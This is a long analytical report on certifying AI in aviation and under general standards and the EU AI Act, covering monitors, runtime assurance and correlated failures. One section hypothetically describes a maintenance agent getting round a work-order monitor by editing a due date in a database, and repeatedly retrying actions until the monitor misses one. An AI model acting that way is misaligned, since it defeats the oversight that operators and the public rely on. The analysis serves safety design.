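EASA has started to turn its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA wrote them so that aviation rules would reflect the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this rulemaking, bases the proposed rules on Issue 02, so they are narrower than the newest concept paper.

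The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems and generative AI will come later. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the framework "deliberately sets boundaries", initially limiting criticality and barring safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. Within these limits, EASA wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", as quoted in AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

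EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026 that would add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation, such as flight operations and air traffic management. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published the second proposal or responded to comments on the first.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks EASA already allows too much. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and cautioned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, which would rule out much of Level 2 and all of Level 3. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such settings. Pilots have jobs to protect, but their technical complaint is fair. They object to a regulator accepting less understanding of a component because it is AI, and EASA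 does this when it accepts a declared domain in place of traceability. This is one reason for the criticality limits.

### The FAA's incremental approach

The American regulator, the FAA, has published less detail. Version I of its roadmap, signed in July 2024, lists principles and planned work and does not mention AGI. The agency expects its existing rules on intended function and hazards to be adequate for some AI, with new methods for showing compliance.

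The roadmap's most important distinction is between learned AI and learning AI. A learned system is frozen before use, so the FAA can have that version and each later update assessed. A learning system changes while in service, which makes it impossible to assess every version. The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic and a lower priority. In 2024 it thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years, but it expected learning systems to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years.

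Aviation already uses some learned systems. The roadmap cites ACAS X, the newest standard for the equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision. Designers based the previous generation's logic on scenarios, whereas ACAS X uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning.

For new projects, the FAA wants companies to begin with less critical functions and to agree on criteria with the agency case by case. It also takes advantage of the fact that society accepts more risk in some kinds of flying than in others. Software that could cause a loss of control needs Level A on an airliner, but the FAA suggests that Level D may be enough on a small drone, where a crash may hurt nobody. Experience with drones can then inform the methods for larger aircraft.

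In its roadmap, the FAA also tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer and never as a person. AI therefore "cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions. The FAA argues that describing AI as a colleague obscures who is responsible, when responsibility should rest with the designer or another accountable person or company. It also argues that such language encourages pilots to expect human behaviour from a machine that malfunctions in quite different ways and that they cannot reason or negotiate with.

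EASA differs more in language than in practice. Its Level 2B describes "human-AI teaming", but the person can override the system and remains accountable. Both agencies would certify the AI as equipment.

Aviation authorities already approve one kind of general intelligence, the human pilot. They don't list every situation a pilot may meet. An examiner watches a candidate handle a sample of them, and the authority relies on the pilot's judgement for the rest. If a machine could do everything a pilot does, an authority might license it in the same way, without requiring an operational domain.

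The FAA does not discuss licensing a machine, but both of its reasons count against doing so. The first, about responsibility, is a legal choice that legislators could change. The second is harder to overcome. A short flight test works for people because someone who lands well in a crosswind and calmly handles a simulated engine failure will probably cope with many similar problems. An examiner cannot assume the same of a machine, which might fly the whole test perfectly and later line up with a road that no trained pilot would mistake for a runway.

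### A draft standard with narrower limits

ED-324/ARP6983 is the industry's planned standard for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to the FAA in August 2025, describes a first issue limited to supervised models that do not change in service, and to assurance level C. If the hazard assessment calls for a higher level, the developer cannot use the standard.

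The presenters said the ceiling "guards against novelty uncertainties". The committee also excluded information security and human factors from the first issue. It plans to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

Even this limited standard has been slow to finish. A first ballot at SAE International ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December. The page also gives June 2027 as the target for a study of what reinforcement learning would require.

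### Whether the boundary is only caution about novelty

The five texts differ in legal force and in scope:

| Text | Status | What it admits | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) | Guidance | AI Levels 1 and 2; supervised learning up to assurance level C, unsupervised at D | AI Level 3, reinforcement learning, symbolic and hybrid AI |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 (2026) | Draft guidance | AI Levels 0 to 3; also reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and, under strict limits, language models | AGI, by name |
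| EASA NPA 2025-07 (2025) | Proposed rules | AI Levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning | AI Level 3, generative AI, learning in service and, initially, high criticality |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Plan | Learned AI with an intended function, starting at low criticality | Learning AI, until research provides a method |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft (2025) | Draft standard | Frozen, supervised models up to assurance level C | Assurance levels A and B, learning in service, other kinds of learning |

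A sceptic could read the table as showing that regulators were nervous about a new technology, excluded language models and unsupervised operation until they got used to them, and will eventually get used to AGI too. The word "presently" in EASA's exclusion seems to support this reading.

Most of the limits fit that description. EASA promised to revisit its criticality ceiling, and the standards committee cites novelty. EASA's March 2024 guidance did not cover language models or Level 3, but its draft a little over two years later does. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft would also let a system qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual if it demonstrably makes operations safer overall, which EASA calls a "net safety benefit". This could never apply where a failure would be catastrophic. A function that normally needs Level C might then need only Level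 D, if EASA's minimum allows it.

The bodies also disagree on some limits. For aircraft, EASA's 2024 guidance and the draft standard both allow supervised learning only up to Level C. Air traffic control software uses a separate scale, with Level 1 the most demanding. EASA excludes Levels 1 and 2 on that scale, while the draft standard allows Level 2. This disagreement about the same kind of model suggests that the limits don't follow from a principle.

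EASA has extended its guidance to new techniques and to systems with more authority, but it has kept requiring a stated job and declared conditions throughout, because the other evidence depends on them. Experience can show that a criticality ceiling was too low, but it cannot so easily replace the declared domain, since regulators gain that experience from systems operating inside such domains. A thousand years of safe automated taxiing would give an assessor very little evidence about an agent that also negotiates contracts and rewrites maintenance schedules.

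As a domain grows, the same amount of evidence covers less of it. Suppose the developers of the runway network describe its domain by six conditions, such as light, weather and distance, and divide each into five ranges. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Twelve conditions would give 5¹², or about 244 million. Developers do not need images of every combination, because many conditions have little effect on one another, but they do need to justify the ones they skip. The maintenance agent has no list of conditions, so its developers cannot count the combinations in this way.

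The boundary is still less sharp than the phrase "narrow intelligence" implies. An applicant could get a flight-deck system certified for taxiing, then take-off, then landing, until it did everything an airline pilot does. Each approval would have its own function and domain, and many people might call the finished product AGI. EASA's method doesn't obviously forbid this. But the certificate would cover only the listed jobs, and the applicant would have to go back to the regulator before adding a new one.

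## The case for certifying a general model one bounded use at a time

Supporters of use-by-use approval think that nobody should have to ask a regulator to certify general intelligence. An applicant can instead get a system approved for taxiing an aircraft, then for take-off, then for landing. Regulators approve functions, so a general model can be one component of an approved system, provided that the rest of the system fixes the model's task, its inputs and what it can affect.

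Some makers of aircraft equipment already treat machine learning this way. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on a conference panel where Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace said engineers verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technique produces it. For its first certifiable machine-learning component, Collins chose the modest job of calculating the best cruising altitude, and it spent over a year working with the FAA to test the approval route. Joby Aviation, an air taxi developer, uses machine learning in its autonomy software only for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS.

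Each of those components does one job, whereas a general model could do far more than its approved job, which raises the innocuity problem described earlier. For use-by-use approval, the developer must show that the model's other abilities cannot affect anything that matters, but doesn't have to show that the model lacks them.

### Fixing the job from outside

Suppose a developer wants a general model to guide an empty airliner from the runway to its parking stand. The job is realistic, since EASA (2025) reports that Boeing has investigated an AI-based taxiing system with the agency, although a general model would be an unusual choice for it. The developer first declares the function and the operational domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* lists other items EASA expects at this stage, including the system's users, what each wants to do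 with it, and a breakdown of its functions to the lowest level. The model might then have a single task, proposing the next stretch of path, while conventional software steers and brakes.

These limits need to be in the equipment around the model. A written instruction to stay on the taxiway is just another input, and the model may not follow it. But if the model's only connection is to a program that accepts a short list of map coordinates and discards everything else, the model cannot send an email, whatever text it generates.

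### Checking every output

Aviation authorities may require "tool qualification", which is evidence that a software tool is dependable enough for a given use, before people rely on its output without checking it. EASA may waive this requirement if somebody fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. Checking one output in ten is not full verification, and a second copy of the same model is hardly an independent checker.

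Verification works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Lufthansa uses AI to plan maintenance for more than 300 aircraft, each with several thousand inspection and maintenance tasks. In Porsche Consulting's *Lufthansa Optimizes Aircraft Maintenance with AI* (2026), the airline's Philipp Krusemeyer says the software calculates a new plan every night and planners review the work packages before they go to production. He adds that aviation law requires the planners to keep control. Even with this review, a planner can schedule up to 30 per cent more aircraft than before. A conventional program could also check the plan for overdue tasks or double-booked hangars without any information about how the AI produced it.

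The same principle can work in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs in which a neural network proposes an escape route and a monitor checks that the route is feasible and safe. If the network fails to find a new one, the aircraft follows the last route that passed, so the network can be unreliable without making the system unsafe.

Human review is less dependable. EASA warns that operators may trust AI too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic. An engineer who has approved 500 correct suggestions may barely read the next one, so an airline that relies on human review needs evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

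### A monitor and a fallback

A taxiing aircraft can't wait for a person to approve each stretch of path. Runtime assurance replaces the human reviewer with a simple, verified monitor that takes control from the model when the aircraft nears a safety limit. The relevant industry standard is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM. ASTM presents the method as an alternative to DO-178C's approach of assuring a component through its design. It wrote the standard with drones in mind but notes that parts may also suit crewed aircraft.

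ASTM calls the unassured component the "complex function". It could be a neural network or an off-the-shelf car part. Four assured components surround it, and in the taxiing system they might work as follows:

1. The input manager compares the satellite position with the wheel speed and passes on only data that are consistent.
2. The safety monitor checks that the proposed path stays on the pavement and clear of other vehicles.
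3. The switch sends the model's path to the steering software, unless the monitor has found a problem.
4. The recovery function brakes the aircraft to a stop.

The monitor must act before the aircraft reaches the limit, because detection and braking take time. At 10 metres per second, the aircraft travels 5 metres during a half-second delay and another 25 while braking at 2 metres per second squared. The monitor therefore has to trigger at least 30 metres before the obstacle, and detecting a fuel truck at 20 metres would be too late. ASTM counts the system as covered only where the monitor can detect the danger and the recovery function can deal with it.

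A monitor can also be too cautious. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the trade-off between switching to the fallback too often and failing to recognise unsafe situations. An aircraft that stops every 100 metres while taxiing is of little use and blocks the taxiway. Stopping is also an unusually good fallback, and it isn't available in flight, where an aircraft needs another assured means of flying and landing.

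The model may still need assurance under this architecture. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how the architecture fits current development rules. For the most critical functions, where the monitor, switch and fallback need Level A, the AI function inside can meet a lower standard but must still reach at least Level C. A developer who buys a general model from another company would struggle to meet Level C, because the evidence includes requirements and tests that the model's maker never produced.

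### What correlated failures do to the numbers

Suppose the taxiing model proposes an unsafe path once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe path in 10,000. If the monitor is no more likely to miss the model's errors than any other unsafe path, the combined rate is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in ten million hours.

A fleet of 300 aircraft that each taxi for about an hour a day accumulates roughly 100,000 hours a year, so it would average one such event a century. Under aviation's usual limits, that rate is acceptable for a hazardous failure but 100 times too high for a catastrophic one.

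Now suppose that some of the model's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor. Both might use the same airport map, for example, and the map might not show a newly dug trench. If c is the share of unsafe paths with such a shared cause, and the monitor misses all of those, the rate becomes:

10⁻³ × [c + (1 − c) × 10⁻⁴] per hour.

| Share of the model's errors that also blind the monitor | Average time between unsafe paths that get through |
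|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 5,000,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 | About 99,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | About 10,000 hours |
| All | 1,000 hours |

If just 1 per cent of the model's errors had a cause that also made the monitor fail, the system would be about 100 times worse, and the fleet would average one event a year. Improving the monitor in other respects would hardly help, because even if it caught every other error, an unsafe path would still get through about once in 100,000 hours.

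Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. Testers can give the monitor thousands of unsafe paths and find that it misses one in 10,000, but they chose those paths, and a shared cause is likely to be something nobody thought of. Testing the monitor on 10,000 of the model's own errors would take about ten million hours of taxiing, unless a simulator could reproduce the same errors faster.

Designers can reduce the correlation by making the monitor different from the model. *GURU* (2026), which describes an AI system for automating critical engineering work, calls this the established defence against shared software faults in nuclear plants. A language model is therefore a poor monitor for another language model trained on much the same text. The model's own uncertainty estimates are not enough either, because they become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data, which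 is when the check matters most.

Fenn and colleagues consider giving the monitor its own sensors, which would remove one cause of failure it shares with the main system. They also cite a competing proposal in which the monitor uses the main system's sensors, on the grounds that its own would probably be worse. A designer may therefore have to choose between a monitor that misses whatever the main system's sensors miss and one with worse sensors.

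### The same model as an assistant and as an agent

Lufthansa Group and EASA have studied a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model under an Innovation Partnership Contract. They presented the work in August 2025, but EASA's announcement gives no results. The software company Nagarro describes a similar product it built for Germany's largest airline, but does not link it to the EASA study. An engineer describes a fault to Nagarro's software in ordinary language, the software finds relevant passages in the official manuals, and an OpenAI model writes an answer based on them. The engineer can ask further questions or pass the case to a specialist.

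Suppose the crew report a flap warning, and such an assistant suggests replacing a position sensor and cites a page of the manual. The engineer can open the page, confirm that it applies to this aircraft, and test the sensor before replacing it. But the engineer will find it much harder to notice if the assistant has left out a more likely cause. An airline that wants to claim full verification should therefore declare a narrow function, such as finding the relevant pages, and leave the diagnosis to the engineer.

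The same model becomes an agent if the airline gives it tools to order parts, reschedule aircraft and close work orders. The industry is moving toward such agents. AviationPros' *Boeing Announces New AI-Powered Platform for Aircraft Data Management, Simplifying Maintenance* lists a new "TechOps AI Agent" among Boeing's digital products, and Lufthansa Industry Solutions' *LHIND Trend Radar H1/2026* (2026) describes AI systems that increasingly plan and control processes themselves.

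| | Assistant | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A suggested step and a page reference | A series of actions in several computer systems |
| Who acts | The engineer | The model |
| When someone can check | Before anything changes | Before each action, but only if the system waits for approval |
| What the check involves | Comparing the step with the manual | Comparing each action with the aircraft's real condition and with the other actions |
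| Fallback | The engineer uses the manual alone | Someone reverses the changes, where that is possible |

Even if the model's weights were identical in both columns, approval of the assistant would be very weak evidence for approving the agent. An airline could seek approval for something in between, such as an agent that can read every record but only draft work orders for a person to release. The industry has not yet agreed where to draw such lines. According to CAPA's *Lufthansa Group EVP highlights need for AI standards in aviation* (2026), Lufthansa Group's strategy chief, Tamur Goudarzi Pour, called the present situation a "wild west" and asked for minimum requirements.

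### When nobody can define "unsafe"

A monitor can enforce only rules that engineers can write down and program correctly. It can enforce "stay on the pavement" by comparing a path with a map, but there is no check that simple for the maintenance agent's inspection records.

Fenn and colleagues set two requirements for a monitor of an AI that performs a highly critical function. The monitor must detect every failure of the AI in all operating conditions, and no failure of the AI may disable it. They think isolating the monitor may meet the second requirement, but they doubt whether the first is feasible. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves trained models. If the decision to switch away from the AI also requires judgement under uncertainty, the monitor may be as hard to assure as the AI.

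Much of what people ask general models to do has no settled standard of correctness. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. A model's summary of a witness statement could be true in every sentence and still mislead an investigator by leaving something out. They also argue that packaging a general model as a specialised tool only makes it look narrow, because its open-ended output and learned biases remain.

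Their argument is convincing for the witness summary, where the tool passes the model's free text to the user. It is weaker for a tool that restricts the model's output, like the radio-frequency assistant described earlier. The model can still pick the wrong frequency from the list, but it can't mislead the pilot with a persuasive paragraph. A wrapper should therefore be judged by whether it reduces the possible outputs to a set that someone can check.

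### When the system has other ways to act

A monitor protects only the channels it watches. Suppose the maintenance agent must get an aircraft ready by morning, and a monitor on the work orders stops it from closing an inspection that nobody has done. If the agent can also run code, it might change the inspection's due date in the scheduling database, where the monitor would not detect it. The agent could do this without any hostile aim, because the new date removes an obstacle to its task.

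A monitor that works well against occasional mistakes may also be less effective against an agent that keeps trying. Suppose the monitor misses one unsafe action in 10,000, and the agent responds to each refusal by trying a variation. If each variation has the same independent chance of being missed, the agent has nearly a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. A designer can reduce this risk by shutting the agent down after a few refusals. For a similar reason, ASTM's 2017 edition treated repeated use of the fallback in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly.

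A monitor doesn't have to match the model's abilities when checking an output is easier than producing it. For example, a simple program can reject a path that leaves the pavement. Checking gets harder as the model becomes more capable when the output is something like a long computer program or a redesigned maintenance schedule, because finding a flaw may take as much skill as producing the work. A more capable model may also find ways around the monitor that the designers missed. The safest response is to take away the model's ability to run code or write to the database, but that also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

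### Refusing the uses that nobody can bound

Supporters of use-by-use approval can accept all these objections and reply that a regulator should refuse such uses. An airline that can't say what would make its agent's actions unsafe, or can't list the systems the agent can change, should not let the agent change maintenance records. Relins and Birks reach a similar conclusion for policing. They recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence, and choosing simpler technology where it will do the job.

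This reply is sound where a regulator controls entry, as in aviation, where an aircraft can't carry passengers with an unapproved taxiing system. In many other fields, a company can give an agent access to its email, accounts and software without asking anyone. Refusing to certify open-ended work is also expensive, because much of the commercial appeal of general systems lies there. Companies will therefore be tempted to describe a broad use as a narrow one, and a regulator would have to examine what the system can affect as well as the function named in the application.

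Even strict refusals don't address some risks. An approval for taxiing covers only what the model can do through the taxiing system, so it doesn't cover a thief copying the weights, another customer connecting the same model to a laboratory, or anything the model does during development, before anyone has declared a use for it. These risks may matter little for a model with modest abilities, but they could be the main danger from a superintelligence.

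The certificate would therefore cover one version of the model, inside one wrapper, for taxiing at the listed airports. EU law similarly ties many of its requirements to an AI system's intended purpose. Another manufacturer that put the same model into a maintenance system would have to make a new case, as with the flap controller. The model's developer could truthfully advertise that an approved taxiing system contains its model, but not that the model is certified as safe.

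## What general AI standards and the EU AI Act can certify

Outside aviation, some standards and laws apply to AI of every kind, so it might seem that a general system could already be certified under one of them. An AGI would indeed fall within the scope of several, but none would lead to a finding that the AGI itself is safe:

| Instrument | What is examined | Who examines it | What a pass would establish about an AGI |
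|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures for managing AI | An outside certification body | Its maker follows those procedures |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing | Nobody | There is no pass |
| IEC 61508, ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 | One safety function and the equipment that performs it | The maker, often with an independent assessor | That function is dependable enough |
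| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system, judged against its intended purpose | Usually the provider | The system meets the requirements for its declared uses |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | How the provider handles the largest risks | The provider, supervised by the EU's AI Office | There is no pass |

### Certificates for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses when it develops or deploys AI. Any organisation can apply, whatever kind of AI it works with. The organisation must assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose safeguards from a list in the standard, and explain any it leaves out. An outside auditor then studies records and interviews staff to check that the organisation follows its own procedures.

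Suppose a company's procedures require its safety team to test whether each new agent can break into computers, and a director to decide whether the results are acceptable. The auditor can confirm that the team ran the tests and that the director made a decision. But the auditor doesn't decide whether the agent was safe enough to release, because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. One company could therefore release an agent that another would reject, and both could keep their certificates.

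Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company manages its work in an orderly way, but it is not a finding about any Claude model.

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary advice organised under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. It doesn't lead to a certificate. A company can describe its work as "aligned" with the framework, but the framework has no pass mark and NIST doesn't check such claims.

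### Standards that start from a safety function

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic equipment that protects people from dangerous machinery and processes. Engineers who use it first identify a hazard, and then a "safety function" that guards against it. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate a burst no more than once in 5,000 years. An automatic relief valve may then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed:

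(1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 1 ÷ 500.

The standard has four safety integrity levels, which resemble aviation's assurance levels except that the highest number is the strictest. Level 2 covers equipment that fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed, so the valve and its controls must meet that level.

Now suppose the owner lets a general AI model run the reactor, and the model causes a dangerous rise in pressure once a year. The valve must then fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it in Level 3. Engineers can calculate this without knowing why the model makes mistakes or what else it can do, because they know the hazard, can estimate how often it arises, and have a valve that the model can't disable. An assessor could approve the protection system without evaluating the model.

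Letting the model perform the safety function itself is much harder. IEC 61508's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any of the four levels except the lowest. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class using existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, and for the third nobody has identified adequate methods. The report contains no requirements, so nothing can be certified against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, but it also covers only AI components involved in a known safety function.

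Car makers have their own version of this approach in ISO 26262, which requires more rigorous development when a malfunction could hurt people more badly, when the dangerous situation arises more often, and when the driver would find it harder to avoid harm. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the approach to AI, including errors that a neural network makes when nothing in it has broken. An engineer can apply it to a network that detects pedestrians, because braking for pedestrians is a defined function of the car. If the same car has a general assistant that books hotels and answers medical questions, the engineer has to show that it can't interfere with the brakes, but the standard includes no method for judging the medical answers.

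### What makes a system high-risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these instruments and, unlike the standards, is binding law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product around it, with an interface and perhaps tools.

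A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act for either of two reasons. It may be a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its intended purpose may include a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it. An agent doesn't become high-risk under Annex III just because it is very capable.

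The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider, the company that puts it on the market, describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider therefore has some control over how the law classifies its product, which the draft guidelines try to limit. If a company presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will assume that those uses are intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

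Under the draft guidelines, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. Splitting a system into several harmless-looking parts wouldn't avoid it either, because the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

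For products, the consequences of failure matter as well as the provider's intentions. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is a safety component even if its maker describes it as an energy saver, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. This test comes closer to what an assessor of a general system would want, but it applies only to components of regulated products.

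### Who checks a high-risk system

The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage the systems' risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and logs, and give users adequate information. Providers must also make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not set a maximum failure rate, as aviation does with its limit of one in a billion.

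"Conformity assessment" is the European term for checking that a product meets such requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself and signs a declaration. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are currently the only Annex III systems that can require an outside assessor. Products follow the procedures of their own sector, some of which require an outside body. Under the ISO/IEC definitions given earlier, a company that assesses its own recruitment system has issued a declaration rather than a certification.

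The accuracy requirement shows why a declared purpose matters. A provider can test a recruitment system on past applications, although people may disagree about who should have been hired. Correctness is hard to measure for open-ended outputs, even in programming, where code can be tested automatically. Relins and Birks cite 2025 research by Rein, which found that code written by general-purpose models often passed automatic tests but was still unfit for use. The provider of an agent for "any office task" would have to choose some tasks to test, and good results on those would be little evidence of accuracy on the rest.

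The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date can generally remain there without complying, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

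### Separate duties for general-purpose models

The provider of a general-purpose model must document the model and give information to companies that build on it, even if nobody uses the model for a listed purpose. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

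By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters and each fragment of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵.

This number is easy to check, but it measures the amount of training and does not directly measure safety. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Its official FAQ answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. Designation therefore lets the Act take generality and autonomy into account in a way that Annex III cannot.

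Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

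Commitment 8 of the code concerns the people who manage these risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the risk that a model helps criminals attack computer networks, one manager might own the risk, while a board committee oversees that manager and an internal auditor checks the work. The provider must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. A serious safety programme would be hard to run without these arrangements, but a provider could have all of them and still misjudge its model.

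Signing the code doesn't give a model approved status. The European Parliament and Council state that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a "presumption of conformity", the legal benefit of following an official European standard. The AI Office can investigate and penalize providers, but the Act doesn't require them to get the office's approval before releasing a model. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

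### One agent under the Act

Suppose a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and builds an office agent on it. The agent can read files, send email and run code. The developer sells it to the airline in the earlier examples, at a time when the high-risk rules apply. How the Act treats the agent depends on what the two companies do next:

| What happens | What the Act requires | Who checks before use |
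|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model | Duties for models with systemic risk | The developer |
| The developer sells the agent for "any office task" | High-risk rules, because listed uses count as intended | The developer |
| The developer sells it for drafting and filing, and clearly excludes high-risk uses | Mainly transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI | The developer |
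| The airline adapts that restricted agent to rank job applicants | High-risk rules, with the airline now counted as the provider | The airline |
| The developer sells a version that identifies people from a distance by their faces | High-risk rules for biometrics, where the use is lawful | An outside assessor, in some cases |
| The airline uses the agent to maintain aircraft | Aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account | Depends on the aviation rules |

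The same model weights could be used in every row. In the second and third rows, even the tools could be identical, and only the developer's description would differ. Treating them differently is defensible for a law about uses, since an airline that buys a filing assistant should not need the same evidence as one that buys a recruitment system. But a pass in one row is not evidence of what the agent could do in another.

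In the fourth row, the airline would have to show that the agent complies, possibly without knowing how the developer trained and tested the underlying model. The developer would normally have to give a new provider the technical documents and access it needs, but the EU AI Act lifts this duty if the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The airline's contract with the developer might still give it some of this information.

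The biometric row describes the closest thing to official certification of a system built on a general model. When one company develops both the model and the system, the amended Act generally makes the AI Office responsible for supervising the system. If the system needs an outside assessment, the office must arrange for a "notified body", an organisation officially designated to do such checks, to assess it before release. The assessor would examine how the system identifies faces, but would have no reason to judge the model's ability to write software or design a virus.

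The amended Act has a code for notified bodies that can assess "Agentic AI". This code describes a technology, and the European Parliament and Council intend such codes to be used alongside others for types of product or biometric system. A notified body might therefore qualify to assess an agent inside a medical device, but the list of codes has no category for a general agent with no particular use.

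### The unfinished European standards

The Act's requirements are broad, so providers need detailed standards to show compliance. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing these at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it reviews each finished standard and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This presumption gives the standard more legal weight than the aviation circulars described earlier, though following it remains voluntary.

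EN 18286 was the first standard to complete this process, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists it as applicable from 14 October 2026. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how an organisation works, but its procedures are designed to help the provider comply with the Act. It leaves the Act's separate requirements for accuracy and human oversight to other standards.

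Those other standards are further behind. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the Act and related laws apply to agents, found that drafts on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, data and cybersecurity had not reached public consultation early in the year. The cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, went to consultation in May and is planned for publication in January 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue.

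To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC have taken the unusual step of allowing a standard to be published without a final vote if the response to the consultation is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then deal with the comments in the next version. Companies get a standard to use sooner, but the first version could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, also asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

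### Agents that fit the law but not the standards

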